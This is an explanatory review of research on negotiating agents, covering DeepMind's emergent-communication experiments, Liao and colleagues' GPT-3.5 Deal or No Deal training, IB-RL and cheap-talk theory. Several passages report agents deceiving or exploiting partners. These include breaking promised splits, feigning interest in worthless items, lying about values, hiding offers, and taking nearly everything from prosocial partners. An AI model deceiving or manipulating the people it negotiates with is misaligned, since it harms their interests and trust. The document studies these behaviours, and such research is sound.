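*Iterative Policy Optimization* trained its model in rounds:

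1. The current model holds 400 conversations with a fixed partner.
2. A second network learns from these to predict the eventual reward after any given message.
3. The model writes eight candidate replies at points in the recorded conversations, the second network scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.
4. The improved model holds the next 400 conversations, for four rounds in all.

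The second network does the job of Facebook's rollouts, but predicts the result directly instead of simulating the rest of the conversation. On new scenarios, the average reward rose from 0.52 to 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the best competing method. In the training scenarios, the agreement rate rose from 81.2% to 87.3%. According to a language model that compared conversations from before and after training, the trained agent revealed the values of its items in 57% of conversations, down from 71%, and claimed every item of the type it valued most in 61%, up from 49%.

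Part of this gain must come from clearing up confusion. When the trained model was given the scenario with three books, a hat and two balls again, it took its partner's preferences into account, proposed taking the books and one ball, and reached a deal in four turns that gave each side 8 points. Looking ahead to later turns mattered less for a weaker model. With a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, the full method raised the reward from 0.12 to 0.38, and a version that considered only the immediate turn reached 0.39.

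### Familiar partners and strangers

The 2017 results suggest checking all such gains by having the trained model negotiate with someone it has not practised with. *IB-RL*, a study from ByteDance, was designed around this check. It trains two separate models together, rewarding each for its own points, so that neither can adapt to a partner that never changes. Some practice games use earlier versions of the partner, which keeps training stable.

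| Study | Practice partner | Partners in the test | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Policy Optimization* | a fixed copy of the untrained model | the same | none |
| Hua and colleagues | not named | not named | none |
| *IB-RL* | a second model that also learns | two large models from other developers | none |

*Iterative Policy Optimization* tested its model on new scenarios but with the same partner it had trained with. Facebook's agents also agreed more often with their practice partner after training, so the rise in agreement is weak evidence that the model avoids the problem those agents had in 2017. Hua and colleagues tested a later model, which combined all six kinds of negotiation, against three opponents. But they used only ten scenarios per game and didn't name the opponents, so a reader can't tell whether the model had trained against them.

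*IB-RL* trained models with 9 billion parameters and tested each in 1,000 scenarios against GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For comparison, it also trained agents the usual way, against one fixed partner. Each cell below gives the agreement rate, the points per completed deal, and their product, which is the average score counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Trained with | Practice partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A copy of itself |
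|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed Qwen model | 89.7% × 7.6 = 6.8 | 79.4% × 3.6 = 2.9 | 59.6% × 3.2 = 1.9 | 56.3% × 6.0 = 3.4 |
| A fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% × 6.1 = 5.3 | 88.4% × 5.9 = 5.2 | (its practice partner) | 46.2% × 6.6 = 3.0 |
| A learning partner, first agent | 97.4% × 5.6 = 5.5 | 94.8% × 5.9 = 5.6 | 98.4% × 5.8 = 5.7 | 71.9% × 7.0 = 5.0 |
| A learning partner, second agent | 97.4% × 8.1 = 7.9 | 92.9% × 6.7 = 6.3 | 92.7% × 6.2 = 5.7 | 70.6% × 7.0 = 4.9 |

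The agent that practised against a fixed Qwen model scored 6.8 with that partner but 1.9 with DeepSeek. It had learned to bargain successfully with one weak partner, and DeepSeek, a stronger one, took most of the points. Facebook's hardest bargainer got good deals from the people who stayed, but this agent failed to reach a deal more often and also got less from the deals it made.

There is weaker evidence that the agent trained against DeepSeek merely learned to exploit that model. *IB-RL* takes the agent's poor results against a copy of itself, with 46.2% agreement, as a sign that it did. But two hard bargainers may fail to agree simply because neither gives way, and the agent did about as well with GLM, which it had not practised against, as with DeepSeek. A strong practice partner may have been enough to teach it skills that work on others.

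In the paper's main comparison, the new agent reached agreement with DeepSeek in 98.4% of games, compared with 86.4% for the best agent trained with a fixed partner. That fixed partner was also DeepSeek, so the comparison favoured the older method. The new agent's lead in points was smaller, at 5.7 to 5.3, because it accepted slightly less per deal. Some of the difference in agreement may have little to do with bargaining, because the models had to learn the game's format from scratch and the test counted a game as a failure if a model produced malformed output three times in a row.

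Two models trained together agreed in 97.4% of their games with each other, but only about 71% of the time with copies of themselves. Although the game is symmetric and each model trained on its own points, the second learned to hold out and took 8.1 points per deal, while the first learned to give way and took 5.6. *IB-RL* updates its two models at different speeds, which may have given one of them an early advantage.

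In a telesales task, *IB-RL* found that training a seller against several fixed partners worked less well than training it against one. A seller trained against three large models in turn succeeded with 64.2% of test customers, compared with 78.8% and 84.6% for sellers trained against a single fixed partner and 89.6% for one trained against a partner that was also learning. The paper suggests that lessons from different partners interfered with one another. It did not repeat this test on Deal or No Deal.

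People could still respond differently from any of these models. Two copies of GLM-5.2 reached agreement in 95.2% of their games, compared with 80.1% for the human pairs in Facebook's dataset. An agent that does well with GLM-5.2 has therefore rarely faced partners who leave.

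## Why self-interested agents ignored cheap talk

Facebook's agents had learned English before they began to bargain, whereas DeepMind's agents started with eleven meaningless symbols that could acquire meaning only through play. Cao and colleagues found that self-interested agents never gave the symbols meaning. These agents bargained well when they could see each other's binding offers, but when they could only exchange symbols, they did no better than agents that could not communicate.

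Cao and colleagues read this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. But the rules of their game explain much of the result, and self-interested agents did learn to communicate in later experiments with different rules.

### The rules of DeepMind's game

The pool holds zero to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has a private per-item value from 0 to 10 for each type, with at least one value above zero. The pool can be worth far more to one agent than to the other, so Cao and colleagues divide each agent's points by what the whole pool is worth to that agent.

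The agents take turns, starting with A. On each turn, an agent can either send a message and propose a split, or end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. Both agents score zero if they run out of turns or if the accepted proposal asks for more items than the pool contains.

The program draws the turn limit at random, between 4 and 10. With a fixed limit of 10, A makes its last proposal in turn 9, and B must then accept it or get nothing. A can therefore wait until turn 9 and ask for nearly everything. The agents learned this strategy. Under a fixed limit, self-interested agents that could see each other's offers took 9.99 turns on average. With the random limit they took 3.55, because neither could tell which offer would be the last.

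The agents communicate through two channels. The proposal channel shows each agent the other's offers. The linguistic channel carries messages of up to six symbols, which are cheap talk because they do not commit the sender to anything and the receiver cannot check them. Three symbols would be enough to state an agent's whole private list of values, since each value is one of eleven numbers.

Cao and colleagues tested the agents with each channel alone, with both, and with neither. When the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make a proposal every turn, but the partner accepts or refuses it without seeing it.

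### Offers helped and symbols did not

Cao and colleagues trained each pair of agents for 500,000 rounds of 128 games and repeated the training from 20 random starting points. The table shows their results for self-interested agents under the random turn limit, with joint reward as a fraction of the largest possible sum.

| Open channels | Joint reward | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.87 | 3.55 |
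| Symbols only | 0.75 | 5.36 |
| Both | 0.87 | 3.43 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 3.00 |

Agents can reach a joint reward of 0.75 without bargaining. Suppose one agent always takes the entire pool. With values drawn evenly from 0 to 10, an item is worth 5 points on average to the agent who takes it, and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. The pair therefore gets about 0.73 of the maximum. If the taker leaves behind the items that are worthless to it, the figure is about 0.80. Both results without visible offers fall between these two numbers, and Cao and colleagues report that the agents with only symbols randomly alternated in taking everything.

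When offers were visible, each agent got more than half of what the pool was worth to it, and the two shares were roughly equal. Both also came down from their opening demands, A by 0.24 of its maximum and B by 0.18.

Cao and colleagues print one of these negotiations. The pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. The last two columns show what each agent would have scored if the other had accepted the offer.

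| Turn | Proposal | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A takes 3 peppers, 4 cherries, 4 strawberries | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B takes 4 peppers, 2 cherries | 30 | 38 |
| 3 | A takes 3 peppers, 4 cherries | 52 | 21 |
| 4 | B takes 4 peppers, 1 cherry | 37 | 35 |

The first offer was invalid because it asked for four strawberries when there was only one. A's only concession in turn 3 was to stop asking for strawberries, which gave up at most one point. B made a more useful concession in turn 4, giving up a cherry worth 3 points to B and 7 to A. The transcript ends there without showing who accepted. If A did, the pair scored 72 out of a possible 77, and the deal was Pareto optimal.

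Neither agent stated its values, but the offers revealed some of them. B twice asked for four peppers and asked for few cherries, so A could guess that B valued cherries less.

### Looking for meaning in the symbols

Most messages between self-interested agents were one symbol repeated, whatever was in the pool. Cao and colleagues trained a model on the messages to check for information that a reader might miss. One recurrent network summarised all the symbols from a negotiation and another summarised the pool. Nine simple classifiers used both summaries to predict A's three values, B's three values and the three numbers in the accepted split.

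The classifier got 21% of A's values and 25% of B's right, compared with 20% when its input was all zeros. It recovered 81% of B's values when the agents shared a reward, so the method could find information when it was present. For the self-interested agents, the classifier also predicted 94% of the accepted split, but it did equally well from the item pool alone because the agents asked for everything on every turn.

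The 20% baseline is odd, because a guess would be right only about 9% of the time if all eleven values were equally likely. Cao and colleagues do not explain the difference, which makes B's small excess over it hard to interpret, though 25% accuracy would hardly count as a working language.

A classifier like this tests only one of the two things communication requires. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish them using terms from a 2019 paper by Lowe, Foerster and colleagues. Positive signalling means that a message carries information about what the sender knows or does. Positive listening means that the message changes what the receiver does. An agent can signal to a partner that ignores it, so evidence of signalling does not prove communication. Evidence of no signalling is more conclusive, because the messages then carry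 no information for the partner to use.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues also warn against the common test of removing the channel to see whether the score drops. The extra parts of the network that handle messages may help an agent learn even if the messages mean nothing. DeepMind's results under the fixed ten-turn limit illustrate this problem. Self-interested agents scored 0.74 with symbols and only 0.23 with no channel, but the difference may not come from what the messages conveyed. A score of 0.74 is again about what a pair gets when one side takes everything, so the agents with symbols may just have closed more deals. Cao and colleagues do not report what those messages contained.

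### Accepting an offer unseen

With only the linguistic channel open, the rules give a self-interested agent almost no reason to bargain. Suppose A sends a message and makes a hidden proposal to keep a share *x* of the pool. Its expected points from that proposal are

p(B accepts | message) · (*a* · *x*)

where *a* is A's list of values. B cannot see *x*, so *x* has no effect on the probability that B accepts. A therefore does best by asking for every item that is worth anything to it, whatever it has just said. It can promise B all the cherries and keep them, and B has no way to refuse the broken promise.

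B has the same incentive when it makes a proposal. Whichever agent accepts therefore gains little or nothing, and no message can change that. Even if B learned A's values exactly, it could not use them to get a better deal. And since the accepting agent would do about as well if the talks failed, it cannot reliably learn from the reward when to accept. That would explain why the agents kept switching between A taking everything and B taking everything.

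In Deal or No Deal, both players must record the same split to score, so talk can settle who gets what even though it is still cheap talk. DeepMind's symbols-only condition has no such rule, so its result is weak evidence about how self-interested agents would use talk under Facebook's rules.

The condition with both channels open is a fairer test, because agents could see what they were accepting and could also use symbols to describe what they wanted. They scored 0.87, the same as with proposals alone, so talk added nothing even though there was still 0.13 of the joint reward to gain. But this doesn't show that the agents had a reason to stay silent. Agents with a shared reward also gained nothing from a second channel, and Cao and colleagues suspect that they got stuck relying on proposals because proposals had a meaning from the start. The same could have happened to the self-interested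 agents.

Training settings also affect the results. In *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), a partial attempt to reproduce the paper, ASAPP Research trained self-interested agents with both channels open. The agents scored about 0.25 with one setting of the bonus for trying varied actions, and at least 0.80 after ASAPP reduced that bonus for proposals and acceptances. A single failure to learn is therefore weak evidence about incentives.

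### What the theory allows

To support their result, Cao and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) for the claim that no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. Crawford and Sobel's model is less strict than that, because it allows partly informative talk between people whose interests differ if the difference is small enough.

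In a lecture on the model, MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of an adviser and a decision-maker. The adviser knows the state of the world *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then chooses an action *y*. Their losses are

decision-maker's loss = (*y* − *t*)²

adviser's loss = (*y* − *t* − *b*)²

The decision-maker wants an action equal to *t*, and the adviser wants one that is higher by *b*, the bias. Both know *b*.

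Exact honesty cannot last. If the decision-maker believed every number, the adviser would report *t* + *b*, and the decision-maker would stop believing. Suppose instead that the adviser only says "low" when *t* is below some cut-off *c*, and "high" when it is above. The decision-maker responds with the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". For the adviser to stick to the cut-off, an adviser at exactly *t* = *c* must find the two actions equally good. Its ideal action, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

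*c* + *b* = *c*/2 + 1/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the two actions are 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who sees *t* = 0.25 would like an action of 0.35, so a slight exaggeration would help, but the only other message is "high". That leads to an action 0.30 above what the adviser wants, while the truthful message, "low", leads to one only 0.20 below, so the adviser tells the truth.

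Communication helps both sides, reducing the decision-maker's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the adviser's from 0.093 to 0.041. A bias below 1/12 would allow a third message. As the bias rises towards 0.25, the cut-off below which the adviser says "low" falls to zero. At 0.25 and above, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information.

In a babbling equilibrium, the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make messages informative, and the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin point out that this outcome is always possible, even when both sides would gain from honest talk. They still find it absurd for people who share a language. People start with the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

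The symbols that DeepMind's agents exchanged had no established meanings. At the start of training they were noise, so it made sense for the agents to ignore them. The agents could therefore have ended up babbling even in a game where informative talk was possible, just because nothing led them to change how they began.

It is hard to say how much talk the theory would predict in a negotiation, because Crawford and Sobel's model has one informed speaker and one listener who decides alone. In DeepMind's game, both agents have private values, either can refuse a deal, and no single number measures how far their interests diverge, as *b* does in the model. Their interests align on who should take the cherries when only one agent values them, but conflict over items that both want.

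Economists have also studied talk in bargaining directly. The title of Farrell and Gibbons (1989), *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, fairly summarizes what Farrell and Rabin take from the paper. People may gain even more than models of selfish bargainers allow. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who could talk before trading gained more than the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit, and they suggest that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

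### Rivals that learned to communicate

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested whether agents trained on their own rewards could learn the partly informative talk that the theory allows. They used a version of Crawford and Sobel's game played on a circle. A sender sees its own target, an angle drawn at random, and sends a single symbol. The receiver, whose target is *b* degrees further round, sees only the symbol and picks an angle. Each agent loses one point for each degree between that angle and its own target.

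The agents want the same thing at *b* = 0, and by 180° any gain for one is a loss for the other. A receiver that learns nothing from the symbol can only guess, which gives each agent an average loss of 90. Information can pass only through the symbol, so average losses below 90 for both agents are good evidence of communication, whereas DeepMind's game has no such clear baseline.

The agents learned to communicate at moderate levels of conflict, with an ordinary training method and no special reward for communicating. They shared more information when the bias was smaller. At a bias of 120°, communication was erratic and negligible, and at 180° the symbols carried no information. Noukhovitch and colleagues searched 100 combinations of training settings at each bias and report the best, averaged over five runs. The results therefore show that self-interested agents can learn to communicate,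 but not how often they would do so under settings chosen without a search.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also found senders revealing information against their own interest. When messages were continuous numbers rather than symbols from a fixed list, the receiver often worked out its own target almost exactly. At a bias of 120°, the sender then loses about 120, whereas it would have lost 90 by staying silent. They call this "manipulation" and reserve "communication" for cases in which both sides gain.

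The sum of the two agents' losses doesn't distinguish cooperation from exploitation. At 120°, a fair compromise gives each agent a loss of 60, while full exploitation gives the sender a loss of 120 and the receiver none, so the total is 120 either way. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore chose between training settings by the sum of the squared losses, which is 7,200 for the compromise and 14,400 for the exploitation. Any classifier that recovers a negotiator's hidden values from its messages has the same limitation, because a high score could mean that the agents are cooperating or that one is revealing information the other exploits.

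### DeepMind's game with a different ending

Noukhovitch and colleagues then rebuilt DeepMind's negotiation game for self-interested agents. With visible proposals, they got similar results, apart from a slight advantage for A. With no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, but it was A rather than B as in the original. The random turn limit did not remove the first mover's advantage in their version.

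They could not reproduce the symbols-only result after several weeks of work and help from the original researchers. In DeepMind's training curves, the two agents' average shares were about equal. In the new version, agent A dominated, as it did with no channel. The results may disagree less than they appear to, because if A takes everything in some runs and B in others, the averages come out equal even though neither agent compromises. Cao and colleagues describe their agents as alternating in much this way.

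To find out why talk did not help, Noukhovitch and colleagues made communication very easy. Instead of sending symbols, each agent chose whether to reveal or hide each of the three numbers in its proposal. The rewards stayed the same. Agent B revealed a lot, but agent A learned to hide everything.

They conclude that A had learned not to communicate, rather than failed to learn how. A was already winning without any exchange of information and would have got less if B could see what it was asking for. So although better training might help agents that cannot work out how to use a channel, it would only make A hide its offers more reliably.

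Noukhovitch and colleagues changed the game so that it ended only when one agent proposed the same split that the other had just proposed. An agent could no longer accept an offer it had not seen. A full pool can be divided in 216 ways, so agents without a communication channel rarely matched, and both did badly. Both therefore had something to gain from talking. When agents could exchange only symbols, each scored higher than it had without a channel, although training was somewhat unstable and the total reward stayed low.

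The new ending resembles Facebook's rule that both records must match, and it restores the safeguard that the hidden offers had removed. With this ending, the same kind of self-interested agent that had ignored cheap talk used it. Cao and colleagues had guessed that repeated games might be needed to make talk credible, but these agents still played one game at a time. It is less clear what the symbols meant. Agents could match each other's proposals by announcing the split they intend to propose, without disclosing what anything is worth to them. The experiment is good evidence that self-interested agents can learn to coordinate through talk, but much weaker evidence about whether they would reveal hidden valuations.

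Language models also gain a lot from talk when their claims have to be compatible. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models divide resources by each submitting an allocation, and a round fails if together they claim more than there is. In the competitive condition, talking beforehand raised the share of rounds without overclaiming from 21.8% to 69.5%, and joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs without talk were always two copies of one model.

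Most of that gain came from avoiding collisions. The share of rounds with the best possible joint result rose from 7.5% to 33.0%, but among rounds that did not fail, it rose only from about 34% to 47%. Even models that begin with a common language therefore missed the best division in more than half of the rounds where their claims were compatible.

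## What a shared reward changes

In the experiments where DeepMind's agents ignored cheap talk, each agent trained on its own points. Cao and colleagues also trained pairs of agents on the sum of both sides' points. They describe both kinds of training with one formula:

reward = α · (own points) + β · (partner's points)

Cao and colleagues compared only self-interested agents (α = 1, β = 0) and prosocial agents (α = β = 1). They divided the prosocial reward by the largest sum each game allowed, so the best split always earned 1.

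Two prosocial agents have no conflict of interest, but they still need to give each item to the one who values it more, and neither can see the other's values.

### Most of the gain came without talk

The table shows how prosocial pairs did with each combination of channels, as a fraction of the largest possible joint reward.

| Open channels | Joint reward, random turn limit | Average turns, random limit | Joint reward, fixed limit of 10 |
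|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 0.99 | 3.71 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.95 | 2.27 | 0.85 |
| Proposals only | 0.93 | 3.10 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.92 | 2.98 | 0.96 |

Under the random limit, the agents that could exchange only symbols did best, reaching the maximum, to within rounding, in at least three quarters of their games. Agents that shared a reward but had no communication channel scored 0.95, compared with 0.77 for silent self-interested agents in the same game. Sharing the reward therefore added 0.18 without any communication, and exchanging symbols added another 0.04.

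The advantage of talk also depended on the turn limit. With a fixed limit of 10 turns, games with talk averaged 0.95 and games with visible proposals averaged 0.96. The average for silent games fell to 0.85, but three quarters of them still scored 0.90 or more, so a minority of very bad games must have pulled the average down. For example, the average would be about 0.85 if one silent game in ten ended with nothing and the rest averaged 0.95.

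Under the random limit, pairs with visible proposals did slightly worse than silent pairs, which is odd because they could have ignored the proposals and played the same way. A shared reward gives agents no reason to hide anything, but it doesn't guarantee that they will learn to use a channel well. Under the fixed limit, the agents with proposals took about nine of their ten turns. Cao and colleagues think the agents were slowly turning their offers into a code, much as bridge players use bids to tell their partners about their cards.

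### How a silent pair can score 0.95

Cao and colleagues included the silent condition because they suspected that a simple strategy might do well, such as one agent taking every item it values at all. That strategy earns about 0.80 of the maximum. A prosocial agent can earn about 0.93 of the maximum by keeping only the items it values at 5 or more, since its partner's value for an item averages 5. Each item is then worth 6.4 points on average to whoever gets it, compared with 6.8 if it always went to the agent who valued it more.

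The rest can come from the choice between accepting and continuing. Suppose A uses this rule to make a proposal that B cannot see. B's values still affect how well the rule is likely to work. The table gives the average value of one item to the agent who gets it.

| B's value for the item | If A decides who gets it | If B decides who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 5 |
| 0 | 4.1 | 5 |

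B should accept A's unseen split when B's values are moderate. When they are very high or very low, B should make its own proposal, which A then accepts. By a rough estimate, this strategy raises the joint reward to about 0.96. The game would end in the second or third turn, which is consistent with the silent agents' average of 2.27 turns.

Cao and colleagues do not report how the silent agents played, so this is only a plausible account. Lazaridou and Baroni cite the experiment as a warning that agents can exchange information through the number of turns they take, whatever their messages contain.

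### One agent reports and the other decides

When prosocial agents could exchange symbols, they took different roles. B, which moved second, used a wide variety of symbols, and Cao and colleagues' classifier could recover 81% of B's values from the messages. It recovered only 26% of A's values, little more than the 20% it recovered from a blank input. A was the listener, which compared B's values with its own and worked out the split.

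A also appears to have used B's messages. The classifier predicted 57% of the accepted split from the pool alone and 80% from the pool and messages together. For self-interested agents, adding the messages had not improved its predictions.

B's report didn't need to be exact. If A values cherries at 7, the report only has to indicate whether B values them more or less than that. This would explain how the pair could reach 0.99 of the maximum even though a classifier could not recover all of B's values.

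The rules are the same for both agents except that A starts, so it would have been quicker for A to report its values. A could have sent them in the first turn, B could have proposed a split in the second, and A could have accepted in the third. With B reporting, the same steps take four turns. But the random turn limit was never below four, and a delay didn't reduce the agents' reward as long as they finished in time.

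Cao and colleagues print one of the conversations. The pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 1, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 9, while agent B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. Neither could see the other's proposals. A sent the symbol 3 six times in each of its turns. B sent 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4.

| Turn | Hidden proposal | A's points | B's points | Sum |
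|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A takes the cherries and the strawberry | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| 2 | B takes the peppers and the strawberry | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| 3 | A takes the cherries | 35 | 38 | 73 |

After B's message, A gave up the strawberry, which was worth one point more to B than to A. The sum rose from 72 to the maximum of 73. A lost nine points, so a self-interested agent would have had no reason to make the change.

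The example shows how a message can change a split, but this pair hardly needed a message. A's first proposal, which an agent would make by keeping everything it values at 5 or more, already secured 99% of the maximum. B's proposal in turn 2 was optimal, and A could have accepted it without seeing it.

### Prosocial agents among self-interested ones

In all these games, both agents had the same kind of reward. Cao and colleagues also trained one agent with a community of ten others. Either one or five of the ten were prosocial, and the rest were self-interested. In each round of training, the program picked a community member at random, had the two agents play a batch of games, and updated both. In half the conditions, the agent could see a label identifying its partner.

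The researchers then tested the agent with only the prosocial members. The table shows how much a self-interested agent took from them, as a fraction of the whole pool's value to that agent.

| Self-interested agent's position | Prosocial members | Symbols only | Proposals, no name tags | Proposals, name tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves first | 1 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Moves first | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
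| Moves second | 1 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Moves second | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

When the agents could exchange only symbols, the self-interested agent took everything or nearly everything, and name tags made no difference. A prosocial partner could not see what it was accepting, and even a very lopsided deal gave it more reward than no deal. Such one-sided splits also reduce the joint reward, earning at most about 0.80 of the maximum on average, compared with the 0.99 that two prosocial agents reached by talking.

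Name tags mattered when proposals were visible. An agent that can't tell its partners apart has to make offers that self-interested agents will accept, and it makes the same offers to prosocial ones. Once it can recognise a prosocial partner, it can hold out for nearly everything with that partner and compromise with the rest. Cao and colleagues found that the numbers the agent had learned to associate with each name clustered by the partner's reward, so the agent had learned who was prosocial from how they negotiated.

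A prosocial agent in the same position did worse than a prosocial pair training alone. Its joint reward with prosocial members of the community ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Cao and colleagues report that a language developed in only one condition, where the prosocial agent moved first, half the community was prosocial, and there were no name tags. They suspect that name tags let the agents tell their partners apart without using their messages.

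Even in that condition, the community did not settle on one code. Each prosocial member used different pairs of symbols most often, and the correlations between members' rankings of the pairs ran from about −0.2 to 0.3. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a study by Graesser, Cho and Kiela in which adding a third agent was enough to produce a shared code. The members of DeepMind's community talked only to the one agent and never to each other, which may be why their codes did not converge.

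### Language models trained on three rewards

Language models offer another way to study the effect of a shared reward, because they don't need to invent a code. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal separately with each of their three rewards: the player's own points (λ = 0), the shared total (λ = 1) and the margin over the other player (λ = −1).

The models started with written instructions and no example dialogues, then improved through up to ten rounds of self-play, training on the above-average dialogues from each round. At the end of a game, each player privately claimed its own share. Liao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play 1,175 games with the models. The workers earned 20 cents per point under the own-points reward and 10 cents per point under the shared one, where scores run about twice as high.

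| | Own points (λ = 0) | Shared total (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement rate with a copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement rate with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Pareto optimal games with a copy | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Pareto optimal games with people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

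The scores in the two columns are on different scales, because the shared reward counts both players' points. Two copies rewarded for their own points scored 5.8 each, or 11.6 together, while two copies rewarded for their combined points scored 12.1 together. The shared reward added only half a point to the pair's total, although it nearly doubled the proportion of games that ended in a Pareto optimal deal.

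The cooperative models may have learned to avoid waste without learning to find the largest total, which would make these results easier to reconcile. They scored 12.1 points with 91.0% agreement, or about 13.3 points per completed deal if both figures describe the same round of training. That is close to the average of 13.2 over all Pareto optimal deals, and below the 15 that a pair would average if it always found the largest total.

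With people, the shared reward helped most before training. The untrained model scored 4.6 under the shared reward and 0.8 when rewarded only for its own points, because people who shared its score guided it past its mistakes, for example by suggesting what to propose. After training began, the cooperative model's score with people peaked at 11.6 and fell before the tenth round. By the end it reached a deal with people in only 64.0% of games, which would limit its average to about 9.6 even if every deal were the best possible. The model trained on its own points reached deals with people more often.

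Long messages may be part of the reason. Cooperative dialogues grew longer with training, while dialogues under the own-points reward became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary. The cooperative models often listed their exact values, which is sensible when neither side can gain by concealing them. People sometimes didn't read these messages to the end and submitted proposals that didn't match. A copy of the model processes every message in full, so practicing with one gives a cooperative agent no reason to be brief.

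Most of the improvement came from learning to finish a game. Before training, GPT-3.5 invented items, forgot its values and made proposals in the wrong format. When Liao and colleagues counted only completed deals, the correlation between training round and score in games with people under the own-points reward fell from 0.29 to −0.04. A simpler experiment supports the same reading. After they trained GPT-3.5 on a few hundred cooperative games played by GPT-4, it scored 11.0 with people before any self-play, close to the best result from self-play.

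The models also sent fewer faulty messages under both rewards. GPT-4 checked each message for false statements about values, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of messages with such a fault fell from 27% to 6% under the own-points reward and from 24% to 4% under the shared one. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the feigned interest in worthless items that Facebook reported in 2017, but the check would not have flagged a request for a worthless item. It also counted lies and confusion together. The nearly equal declines suggest that the models mostly stopped making mistakes, since a change in the motive to lie should have produced a difference between the two rewards.

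### What went wrong under strict competition

Training at λ = −1 failed. Copies of the model agreed with each other more and more often, but they did not improve against GPT-4, and about 95% of games in early tests with people ended without agreement.

The models had learned to submit the other player's share instead of their own. With the pool of four books, two hats and a ball, for example, two models might agree that A gets the hats and B gets everything else. A then claims the books and the ball, and B claims the hats. The two claims still add up to the pool, so the program records a deal, though each player receives what it had promised to the other. If a person played B with a model as A, the person would claim the books and the ball as agreed, the model would claim them too, and both would score zero.

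Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to how few early games ended in a deal, which meant that an odd habit could spread if it happened to produce one. They had also changed their filter to keep zero-scoring games in which the players agreed, which rewarded agreement for its own sake.

That change fits the objective poorly, because two capable players who care only about their margin have nothing to gain from agreeing. The low agreement rate is therefore poor evidence of bad play under this reward. In the swapped proposals, however, the two copies clearly settled on a convention that nobody else shares.

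### Later training of language models

Several recent studies train language models on related rewards. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) rewards models with a score for collective alignment and gives them zero for failed talks. The agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. As in Liao and colleagues' work, models with a common target learned to finish more of their talks. The models took on different personas, so the results are only weak evidence about dividing items with hidden valuations.

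*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) also has models practise together, train on their successful attempts and repeat. To guard against training on lucky guesses, the program first looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn a good reward, then picks the best attempt that follows such a sequence. Liao and colleagues' filter had no such step and compared every game with the average over all games, so a dialogue could pass because the two players happened to want different items.

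Other researchers still train models to compete. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) includes a negotiation game in which players with private valuations exchange five types of resource, and it measures success by win rate. That measure is close to λ = −1. It records which player came out ahead but not whether the two traded well.

Even models whose interests don't conflict can coordinate badly. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, each model pursues its own private projects, and in some scenarios both can reach their best result at once. In those scenarios, talking raised joint efficiency from 56.8% to 87.2% and the share of rounds with the best joint result from 39.7% to 70.2%. The models could find the best allocation when one of them had all the information. The study concludes that too little information exchange does not by itself explain why they fell short of the best result. They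 also had trouble forming a joint plan and keeping to it.

Coordination was easier for DeepMind's prosocial agents because only one agent's proposal determined the split. One agent could report its valuations, and the other could decide how to divide the items. When models submit their claims separately, both have to act on the same plan.

### Does language need cooperation?

Cao and colleagues present their results as experimental evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They link this to a hypothesis about the origins of human language, citing *The evolution of language* (Nowak and Krakauer, 1999), a study based on evolutionary game theory. Later reviews repeat the finding; *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), for example, reports that prosocial agents favour cheap talk and get better results than selfish ones.

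Prosocial agents learned to talk, so a shared reward can be enough for communication, at least in this game and under the random turn limit. This result doesn't establish that a shared reward is necessary, which would require evidence that agents fail to communicate whenever they don't fully share a reward. Cao and colleagues tested only β = 0 and β = 1, and at β = 0 the rules gave agents almost no use for talk when proposals were hidden.

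Rival agents learned to communicate in experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues, so agents don't need identical rewards to learn to communicate. They do seem to need some common interest.

The wider literature can't settle much more than this, because few researchers have studied non-cooperative settings. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, found only one work in which agents competed for rewards without any common goal. Competition may help in some settings. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* cites research by Liang and colleagues in which it led to better communication protocols.

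### Who gets what

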